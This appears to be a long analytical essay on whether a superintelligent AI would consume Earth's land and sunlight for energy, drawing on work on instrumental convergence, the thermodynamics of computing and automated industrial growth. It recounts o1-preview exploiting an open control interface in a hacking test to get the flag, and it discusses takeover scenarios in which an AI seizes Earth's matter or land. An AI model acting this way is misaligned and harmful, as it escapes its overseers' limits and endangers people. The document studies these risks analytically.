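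The bias towards keeping one's desires could help to protect the Earth. If a system's goal calls for only a limited amount of energy, keeping the goal also means keeping that limit. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality does not require a system to preserve its goals. If that is right, we have less reason to expect a system to keep its goal, whether that goal limits its demand for energy or drives it to seek ever more.

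### When power is worth having

Tarsney defends part of the claim with a simpler model. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three outcomes, and it always maximizes expected utility. Its goals are random in a weaker sense than in Gallow's model. Tarsney favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of values, and assumes the agent almost certainly cares about something. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes.

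If a move widens an agent's range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent will prefer it with probability one. Tarsney suggests that energy, money and computing power might do this, since they could raise the chance of success at any goal, though he admits that this takes a good deal of idealizing. For example, clearing a forest for solar panels gives the agent more electricity but rules out the outcomes in which the forest is still there. The range therefore doesn't widen in every direction, and an agent that wanted to keep the forest would be worse off.

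Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all of them. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. If it is happy with only one outcome, it does better in the second position, which raises its chance from 11% to 25%. We therefore cannot say which position an agent would choose without knowing which outcomes it wants.

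The uncertainty matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any goal-seeker would want that power, unless its prospects were already good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence in a world with many agents, where none can hope for such power. The theorem therefore applies best to the case that worries people most, a single system with a real chance of taking over.

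Power need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone asked for something different, so each has complete power over the order. Sunlight is harder to share, because a panel and a leaf cannot both absorb the same light. But Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that some might dislike seeking power for its own sake. His theorem covers a trained system only if it plans as his agent does and its goals are about as unpredictable as the agent's.

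### Would training produce a system that does not stop?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that developers select for systems that keep going, so his argument does not rely on random goals. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers will pay for a machine that cures cancer, and a machine can't do that if it gives up easily. Training on harder and harder problems rewards it for noticing errors, backing up and trying another way.

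Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a hacking test, o1-preview had to break into a program on another computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The target program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to look for the fault. When it could not repair the program, it started a new copy with a command that printed the flag. Yudkowsky compares o1's behavior to that of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything. He argues that nobody could make an equally simple program that played as well but gave pawns away.

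Both examples show persistence in reaching a goal, but not a goal without an end. Finding the flag completed o1's task, and Yudkowsky reports no attempt to collect more flags or computers afterwards. Stockfish contests every pawn, but it never tries to take over another computer to help it play, because it searches only over chess moves. A superintelligence that searched over every action in the world would have more ways to get energy. A very hard task might require a great deal of energy, but the superintelligence could still stop when the task was done.

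Commercial pressure could also either lower or raise energy use. Developers pay for the electricity their models use, so they have a reason to reward models for solving problems with less. But cheaper answers may bring more customers and more problems to solve, so a company's total use could grow even if every task had an end. Yudkowsky adds that if one company stopped at an easygoing AI, another would keep going. In that case, the demand for energy would come from rivalry between companies rather than from the goals of one machine.

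Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that if training leaves a system with a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one may have no limit, and the system could always do slightly better on that goal with slightly more energy. He thinks this would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's output. If each goal independently had a 2% chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be 87%, but if each had a 0.1% chance, it would be under 10%. Nobody knows the right figure, and the goals would hardly be independent. He expects unlimited goals because he thinks limits on space, time and effort make a goal more complicated, so training is less likely to find it. Even then, the system would act on an unlimited goal only if its other goals did not weigh strongly enough against what that goal required.

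### Evidence from trained systems

Trained agents sometimes learn to pursue more of something than their designers intended. Thorstad describes one that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation when researchers moved it to new surroundings. Another, meant to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys too. Where keys were common, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

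Thorstad argues that these agents were very simple and that a model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. He told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why that would be wrong. This shows that the model can recognize an unacceptable plan, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do, because a system can describe good behaviour without consistently behaving that way, and GPT-4o had no means of carrying out the plan.

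A more useful experiment on energy would give a model a task with a clear finish and let it acquire more computing time for free. Researchers could then measure how much it acquired after finishing the task, and whether charging a small price stopped this. They would need to vary the task, because a model that keeps computing to check a difficult proof is doing something different from one that hoards computing time.

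Even a clean result would be hard to extend to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky observes that an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe has never been offered the chance. No model tested so far has been offered it either. A system that stops at a few extra servers may want no more, or it may not yet be able to get more.

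## Would it use the energy now or save it for later?

A superintelligence that wanted all the energy it could get would still have to decide when to use it. If it did best by saving energy for the distant future, it might have no urgent use for solar panels on the Earth. The case for saving comes from computing, though mining, building and transport also take energy. The minimum energy needed for computing falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder, so the same amount of energy could power more computing later.

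### What computers need energy for

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified this minimum in 1961. It applies to discarding information, not to calculation as such. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so a computer that has discarded the inputs can't recover them from the output.

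The cost follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (a measure of how many different states a system could be in) never falls. A memory bit that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so for each bit that it erases the computer must give off at least

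*Q* = *kT* ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (27 °C) takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The 6 PW that solar panels on all the land might supply could therefore power at most about 2 × 10^36 erasures per second.

Modern computers use about a billion times as much energy as this limit requires, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. The gap depends on which step one counts. According to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, switching a logic gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, which is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times the limit. Sending a bit from one chip to another takes 10^-12 to 10^-11 joules, or roughly a billion times the limit. They estimate that one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, so 6 PW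 would power about 4 × 10^28 of these operations per second on chips of that time.

Ho and colleagues also estimate how efficient ordinary chips could become. A transistor needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and even a very simple operation on 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors. Charging the wires between transistors probably takes more energy still, and engineers have barely reduced those wires' capacitance per centimetre in one or two decades. From this, they estimate a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate is rough, since their range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

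If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, chips would reach this ceiling in about 20 years. Each operation would still use as much energy as erasing 74,000 bits at Landauer's limit. That is roughly as efficient as a human brain running on 20 watts, if the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, which is a high estimate.

### Computing without erasing

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that computers can avoid discarding information at many steps, which Landauer had thought most real computing would require. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes his method for converting any program into a reversible one, in which each step preserves enough information to undo it. The computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. Because this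 erases nothing, Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy use only for setting up the input and writing the output.

A real machine would still use some energy. It has to clear new memory before using it and erase wrong bits to correct errors. It also loses energy to a kind of friction when it runs at any useful speed. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) explains that the friction loss per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Running very slowly also uses energy, because errors build up while the machine waits. If an operation takes time *t*, it uses roughly *a*/*t* of energy for friction plus *bt* for errors, where *a* and *b* depend on the hardware. The total is lowest at the speed where the two amounts are equal.

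Down to that speed, the slower a machine runs, the less energy it uses per operation. A machine that halves its speed performs half as many operations per second at half the energy each, so it draws a quarter of the power. The same power could then run four such machines, which together would do twice the work of the original. A superintelligence could therefore get far more computing from a fixed supply of energy, but only by building far more hardware. It would need fewer solar panels for each calculation but more material, and perhaps more ground, for the computers.

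Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them. That would be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence than for a chip company, which has customers waiting.

### Would better efficiency reduce demand?

More efficient chips use less energy for a given job, but they also make computing cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect. If chips became 200 times as efficient and customers responded by buying 2,000 times as much computing, energy use would rise tenfold.

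How much energy a single superintelligence would save with more efficient chips depends on its goal. With chips 200 times as efficient, the cure-seeking system that stops at 9 TW would need only about 0.09 TW, even though it would do nearly twice as much computing. The version whose chance of failure falls more slowly would go from 31 TW to about 2 TW. The paperclip system would get 200 times as many paperclips from each terawatt but would still never stop. Efficiency therefore protects the Earth only from systems with limited goals, which were already less dangerous.

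An economy might behave more like the paperclip system. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) imagines superintelligent systems running firms in a market with almost no regulation, after developers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals they intend. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so over time the market selects for growth, whatever anyone intended. These firms would use resources extremely efficiently, but Pueyo expects them to put the savings into further growth, causing an "extreme rebound effect" and general ecological disruption.

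He also argues that energy would become the one resource that mattered, because advanced technology could use it to replace most of the others. A firm with enough energy could, for example, recover metals that have scattered through the environment. But he allows that the economy might keep growing through online services without using more energy or materials, and notes that mature ecosystems keep producing species that process more information after their total growth has stopped.

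Pueyo deliberately leaves restraints out of his thought experiment, and he doesn't estimate how large the rebound would be. Governments could cap or tax energy use. Under a cap, efficiency would let firms do more with the energy allowed. Without such a limit, there is no reason to assume that better chips would keep more of the Earth uncovered.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings. Empty space is at about 3 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and it cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather its resources and then do almost nothing until space was much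 colder. They call this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and offer it as a reason why astronomers see no aliens.

By their calculation, the background temperature will reach its minimum of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. They think 10^-8 kelvin is a more realistic operating temperature, because of limits on how small a memory bit can be. Space will get that cold in about 270 billion years, when a joule could erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

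The gain builds up very slowly. Multiplying by 10^30 takes about 100 doublings, so on these figures the value of a stored joule doubles about every 14 billion years, roughly the present age of the universe. Waiting a thousand years would add only one part in 20 million, so the system trying to cure a disease would have no reason to wait. Waiting makes sense only for a system that doesn't need its results by any particular time, can keep its stores safe for longer than the stars have existed, and can stop every part of itself from using them early.

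Bennett, who showed how to make computing reversible, objected to Sandberg's thermodynamics, together with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly. They argue that erasing a bit takes *kT* ln 2 of energy only if the computer dumps its entropy into surroundings at temperature *T*. The computer could instead put the entropy into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Each bit of entropy that such a thing can still absorb allows the computer to erase one bit, whatever the temperature of space.

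For example, an engine could run on the temperature difference between a kilogram of water at 360 kelvin and another at 300. It could power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler water, until both kilograms reached 330 kelvin. The water's total entropy would rise by about 35 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 3.6 × 10^24 bits. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so it will be the same in a trillion years. The universe is still full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets.

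According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference within it. Even then, it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container. The radiation would be colder than the civilization's own matter, so an engine could run on the difference straight away and put the entropy into the container. The civilization could repeat this for as long as it had matter to build containers. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it another reason to take control of as much matter as it can, including matter with no other use.

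The objection seems right for the universe as it is now. Both arguments are rough for the very distant future because, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, neither models how the radiation thins out as space expands. But even if waiting brings no reward, they haven't shown that it does any harm. Water in perfectly insulated tanks, for example, would be just as useful later. A superintelligence would have a reason to hurry only if something were running down or a rival might take it.

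### The Sun burns in the meantime

The supply of sunlight is running down in this way. Every second, the Sun gives out as much energy as humanity would use in 600,000 years at the present rate, and nearly all of it escapes into empty space. Even a system that planned to use no energy for a trillion years would have a reason to collect sunlight now and store the energy.

Nick Bostrom made the moral version of this argument in 2003, under the name "astronomical waste". He estimated that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives for every second it delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies. Even so, he argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so never settling them would be far worse than settling them late, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over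 ten million years. A superintelligence with quite different goals could put its own safety before speed for the same reason.

How much the lost sunlight matters also depends on technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. If a civilization could convert any kind of matter into energy, it could let the stars burn and lose almost nothing. A civilization that could get energy only from fusion would lose a tenth or more of all the energy it could ever get from the star, because fusion turns less than 1% of hydrogen's mass into energy.

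In 2025 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that a superintelligence would take the Sun apart, more for building material than for fuel. Physics limits how fast a computer can run, and the limit rises with the computer's total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Reversible computers would need to contain this energy, but they would not use it up. The Sun holds the great majority of the mass within four light-years, so Taylor expects machines to convert at least half of it into computers and other equipment within 10,000 years. She thinks a single system in control would do this because it could always turn the machines into something else later, and that competing systems would do it to get ahead of each other.

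One reader objected that the work would take longer than 10,000 years. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it gives out in 20 million years, so finishing in 10,000 would require about 2,000 times its present output. Hydrogen fusion could supply that energy, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 3,000 times what it takes to lift a kilogram off the Sun. Getting rid of the waste heat at that speed would be harder, and Taylor gives no design that would do it.

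Another reader argued that people would never allow the Sun to be taken apart if they were still in charge. Many will want to keep living and having children on Earth, in their own bodies, so it would probably take a dictatorship to override them. He added that taking the Sun apart would gain very little, because a society could build a large industry with a thousandth of it or send probes to take apart other stars. The reply was that even a two-year delay would put some galaxies out of reach forever, because the universe is expanding. By that estimate, though, the loss would be only about four parts in ten billion of everything within reach, and it is hard to imagine most people giving up the Sun for that.

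This objection doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that has already taken over. The same reader also doubted that such an AI would necessarily want the Sun, since it would have to care about getting the last few galaxies at the edge of its reach.

### What each view means for the Earth soon

The most obvious danger would be a superintelligence that spent energy as fast as it could collect it. It would start on Earth with very little power, and every new panel would be useful to it immediately.

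A superintelligence that planned to save energy for later might not be much safer, because the civilization Sandberg and colleagues describe expands before it waits and leaves machines behind to stop anyone else from using its resources. They estimate that turning the Earth's mass alone into energy in the far future could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today. A patient system might therefore settle for one planet, which could be Earth. It wouldn't need to disturb the surface for billions of years, but it might not let humans keep the power to interfere.

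If Bennett and colleagues are right, a superintelligence would want control of the Earth's matter but would lose nothing by using it last. It could take control without clearing any forests, but humans would no longer decide what happened to them.

The argument from wasted sunlight gives a system a reason to hurry, but mainly to collect light near the Sun rather than on the Earth. The Earth intercepts so little of the light that a system that caught all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. A short delay wouldn't matter much either. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a year's delay loses about a five-billionth of what remains. But a system has to build its first factories somewhere, and it might cover much of the Earth to reach the Sun sooner.

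Taylor's machines could end life on Earth by taking away the Sun, even if they never touched the planet. They could prevent this by lighting the Earth artificially, but they would do so only if someone wanted them to. Matching natural sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's present output.

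## How fast could solar collectors spread across the Earth?

A solar panel adds to the energy supply only after it has produced as much energy as the mining, smelting and factory work needed to make it. The time this takes is its energy payback time. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, or million joules) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days. A thousand of these panels would produce enough energy each day to make another hundred, which is growth of 10% a day. Because the new panels start contributing straight away, the total would double in about seven days rather than ten.

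If the payback time is *T*, the growth rate *g* cannot exceed 1/*T*, and doubling takes at least *T* × ln 2, or about 0.69*T*. Growing that fast would require putting all the electricity into making more panels and getting every other input free. An economy that runs on solar power cannot grow faster than its panels for long, so a long payback time also limits the growth of factories and data centres.

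### Factories that build factories

Binder, whose solar film could deliver about 6 PW if it covered all the land, has worked out how fast an economy might grow if robots and AI did all the work. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with today's production methods. At present there is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff. If machines could do every job, factories could build more factories and the robots to run them.

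Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together if the economy reinvested all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann devised this calculation.

Suppose an economy has two industries, energy and machinery. Raising energy output by one unit a year takes one unit of energy and half a unit of machinery. Raising machinery output by one unit a year takes half a unit of energy and a quarter of a unit of machinery. If the economy produces two units of energy and one of machinery a year, growing at a rate *g* takes 2.5*g* units of energy and 1.25*g* units of machinery. Its output therefore allows a growth rate of 0.8 a year. Energy's own payback time would allow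 a rate of 1, and machinery's a rate of 4. The whole economy grows more slowly than either rate because each industry also has to supply the other.

Binder uses real data to calculate a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year for an economy where robots replace workers, factories run day and night, and there are no offices or other buildings that only humans need. Output would roughly triple every year and double in about seven months. But this economy still burns fossil fuels. When he replaces them with electricity from today's solar farms, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year, which means doubling every 17 months. Most of the slowdown comes from the power industry, whose payback time rises from about a month to nearly 19 months, compared with under three weeks for a steelworks or a machine shop.

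Even 0.48 may be too high for a solar economy that needs power at night. In the series' first post, Binder allowed for four hours of battery storage and got 0.45, using projected costs for 2030. A reader objected that four hours was not nearly enough, and Binder agreed. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) counts the storage and grid that solar power needs to provide a dependable supply, and finds that most complete systems return less than ten times the energy put into them. A system that lasted 25 years and returned eight times its energy would take about three years to produce as much energy as was put into it, so an economy running on it could not double in less than about 26 months. Some designs come close to a return of one, at which a system uses all its output to replace itself and cannot grow. An industry trying to grow quickly could reduce the need for storage by shutting its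 factories down at night.

### A panel like plastic sheeting

Today's solar panels pay back slowly partly because they are built to last for decades. That makes sense when the economy grows by a few per cent a year. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow more than a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, and the machine would soon be a negligible part of the total. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that such an economy should build cheap equipment and replace it often. With this and other changes, and using only methods that exist or once existed, he gets a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

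His solar film goes much further. He designed it, with help from the AI model Claude, to last one year. It would roll out over the ground like farmers' plastic sheeting, held down by steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would absorb the light between sheets of plastic. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel of the same area, and take 4.1 MJ of energy to make. At an average output of 40 watts, it would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

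The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the film does. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres and be available at night, each watt of average output takes 0.15 MJ for the film, 0.57 MJ for cables, converters and transmission lines, and 0.17 MJ for storage. The total is 0.90 MJ, which one watt of output supplies in 10.4 days. At this distance, storage saves more energy than it takes to build, because a line that carries only daytime power needs about two and a half times as much metal as one that carries the same energy steadily.

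The storage would be iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting it rust. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, but the ore is almost free. Binder's least certain assumption about them is that the catalyst, which has so far worked for hundreds of hours, would last a year.

Factories take energy to build as well, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have produced much. If the economy grows at a rate *g* per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/*g* days. Faster growth therefore spreads the energy used to build each factory over fewer products. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, Binder estimates a total payback time, in days, of

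*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

Setting the growth rate, *g*, equal to 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, gives growth of 5.4% a day and a payback time of nearly 19 days. This raises the shortest possible doubling time from about seven days to 13.

Delays lower the limit again, because the industry spends energy on materials before the finished panels produce any. If the payback time is *T* and every panel starts work *L* days after the energy for it has gone in, growth can be no faster than the solution of

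*g* = (1/*T*)*e*^(-*gL*)

If the payback time is ten days, a ten-day delay raises the doubling time from about seven days to 12. Binder estimates a separate delay for each step. For example, refining copper takes about a week, and a new solar field cannot generate power until sunrise.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
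|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that all the factories stand side by side. With up to 12 days of transport added to every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is still between about ten days and a month. If the industry used factories as heavy as today's, the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would take 32 days to double, not counting any delays.

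These limits apply only to the energy supply, and a real economy could grow more slowly. The film needs perovskite cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a vast supply of robot labour. Other industries could also slow growth. When Binder makes energy free in his model of present-day production, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because growth is then limited by how fast machine tools and steel can be made.

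### From 18 terawatts to all the land

Binder starts from 18 TW, roughly what humanity uses now. At 40 watts per square metre, his film would have to cover 450,000 square kilometres to supply that much power, an area about the size of Sweden and 0.3% of the Earth's land. Growing from 18 TW to 6 PW is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings.

| What sets the pace | Doubling time | Time from 18 TW to 6 PW |
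|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms, with robot labour | 17 months | 12 years |
| Today's other industries, with free energy | 5.5 months | 4 years |
| Binder's film, made in factories like today's, without delays | 32 days | 9 months |
| Binder's film and lighter factories, with delays | 16 days | 4.5 months |

These times assume that solar collection grows exponentially at a constant rate and that heat, land and people don't stop it. They also leave out the time needed to reach 18 TW from what solar panels supply now, about 0.3 TW on average. That would add about six doublings, or more than eight years at the slowest rate in the table and about three months at the fastest. Other sources of energy could help the industry through this stage.

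In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of his work, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI could do all human work, because at first there would be few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. The next doubling would take another two years. If the remaining 6.4 doublings needed to cover the land took 17 months each, the whole expansion would take about 15 years.

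Film that lasted one year would also need replacing every year once the land was full. This would take only about 3% of the energy it produced, since the film would generate the energy used to make it in 10.4 days. But the industry would have to make and lay about 15 billion tonnes of film a year, so it would probably switch to something more durable when growth ended.

### Running out of metals

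The table gives Binder's figures, in millions of tonnes, for four materials that could run short. Total resources are the present reserves plus other deposits that geologists think miners could eventually extract. The last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Total resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
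| Caesium | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no estimate | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no estimate | about 480 TW |
| Copper | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | about 1,100 TW |

If output doubled every 16 days from 18 TW, the caesium reserves would last four weeks and the copper reserves a little over three months. Any substitute would have to be ready before the metal it replaces ran out.

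Binder's design already uses little copper, about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 5.5 tonnes per megawatt, as in today's solar plants, and calculates that 3.6 PW would take 20 billion tonnes. The difference is larger if the 5.5 tonnes is per megawatt of peak output, as is usual for solar plants, because average output is several times lower and the copper needed per average megawatt is therefore several times higher.

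The speed of mining looks like a harder problem than the size of the reserves. Doubling from 3 to 6 PW would take about 2.6 billion tonnes of copper. Mines now produce roughly 23 million tonnes a year, so the industry would have to extract more than a century of current output in 16 days. It would have to dig up and crush half a trillion tonnes of rock, at about 200 tonnes for each tonne of copper. Binder's estimates include the energy for mining, but opening that many mines would take more than energy.

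Slower growth would make mining much easier. Binder expects copper mines to need two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the economy's first several doublings, as the best ores run out. He finds that depletion of metals and other minerals together would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, covers robots rather than power. It divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps using sensors to advise each of them in real time. Forethought estimates that this guidance could double what each worker produces, and that better-run firms could triple output again. Former office workers moving into manual jobs could double it once more. Multiplied together, these gains come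 to about tenfold, which, in the summary, Forethought expects within a few years.

Robots then take over the manual work and start to build more robots. Forethought gives two reasons why their number might double in about a year. The first is that US manufacturing uses equipment and buildings worth about twice what it produces annually, so it would need about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. The second is that a $100,000 robot working day and night at twice the pace of an average worker would do work worth about $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this to between one and two years, but not having to pay human engineers and managers would shorten it to about one.

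Forethought's result agrees with Binder's first estimate, but the two are not independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method based on manufacturing. The second estimate is also very sensitive to the price of a robot. Binder assumes $30,000 instead of $100,000 and gets a payback time of six weeks. Forethought is not consistent either, since it also writes in its appendix that doubling might at first take a few years.

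The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Forethought suggests that doubling might then take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It expects robots to become easier to make with practice, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If solar panels spread as fast as the robots, starting with a doubling time of one year, going from 18 TW to 6 PW would take two to seven years.

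The note takes this kind of extrapolation too far when it estimates how fast robots could multiply before the Earth ran out of energy for them. Its most aggressive calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second. Robots cannot keep getting cheaper with practice at the same rate forever, because their materials take a certain amount of energy to produce. Binder's estimates start from that energy, so they are a better guide to how fast robots could eventually multiply.

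### How small machines could go faster

A thinner collector contains less material, so it recovers the energy used to make it sooner. Freitas estimates that "gray dust", airborne machines powered by sunlight, could copy itself in about 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) if the machines were a micrometre across, and in about 17 minutes if they were a tenth of that size. A diamond film one micrometre thick would weigh 3.5 grams per square metre. At his figure of 100 MJ per kilogram for building with carbon, each square metre would take 0.35 MJ to make. If it also averaged 40 watts, it would recover that energy in about two and a half hours, close to his estimate for the larger machines.

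Single-celled algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, but they don't send electricity to a factory, and a cloud of dust would have the same problem. Binder points out that a nanotechnology that moved power across a continent and stored it overnight would still need cables and batteries, so it would take weeks to double. Machines that did everything in one place might double in several days. Ordinary factories could also copy themselves faster if they were smaller. A commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a machine shop a fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scales.

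Freitas's machines that eat living things would not need to wait for sunlight. He imagines a single replicator of about 70 million atoms that takes 100 seconds to reproduce. With unlimited food in reach, its descendants could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours. But the wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place, or six hours from 10,000 release sites. Living things contain little sulphur, and a shortage of it could slow the machines' reproduction by a factor of up to 41.

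Their own heat would slow them much more. If they had to keep the Earth's average temperature below 27 °C, they would reach that limit after converting 0.001% of the biosphere. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of half an hour. Even if they let the Earth warm almost to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take around 12 days. Freitas's figure for the mass of living things is about twice the usual modern one, and using the modern figure would roughly halve all the times that are limited by heat.

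Those months would give people time to respond, but as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes, Freitas also concluded that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Large solar collectors would be far easier to notice than microscopic machines, so the hard part would be stopping whoever was building them.

### What could slow the spread

Binder admits that robots, vehicles and computer chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and hard to analyse from basic physics. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not the first, because even unlimited money might not expand such a complicated industry quickly. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs,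 and that the economy could make up for slow factories by building more of them. That works only if construction starts early enough, because at a doubling time of 16 days, a chip factory that took a year to build would have to serve an economy more than a million times larger than the one that began it.

Construction times also cast doubt on Binder's fastest scenario, in which collectors would cover all the land in 134 days. He assumes that robots could build most factories in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in up to five weeks. Nobody has built heavy industry at anything like that speed. Tesla took 168 days to build its Shanghai car factory, which Binder cites as an example of best practice.

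A few tasks that machines could not do might also stop the growth. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that improve most slowly hold back total output, and productivity growth falls sharply if the share of tasks that machines can do stops rising, however good machines become at those tasks. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth would raise solar power only from 18 to 360 TW, enough to cover 6% of the land. Covering all the land without more workers would require machines to do all but one task in 333.

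People would also consume some of the output. If they consumed half of what the solar economy produced, its growth rate would fall from 0.48 to 0.24 a year, and covering the land would take 24 years. A misaligned AI that had taken over would not need to supply people with any of the output.

These models also leave out the time needed to acquire the land. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that regulation causes no delay. But somebody owns or governs nearly every field, and many owners would refuse to sell or would demand a very high price. One commenter on the first part compared humans to unimportant native creatures on a planet where someone else is building automated factories. If the creatures had something the factories needed, the builders could pay them for it, trick them, push them out or kill them. Buying the land would require only money, and a rapidly growing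 economy would have plenty. Taking it from people who fought back could destroy the panels and power lines that the growth depended on.

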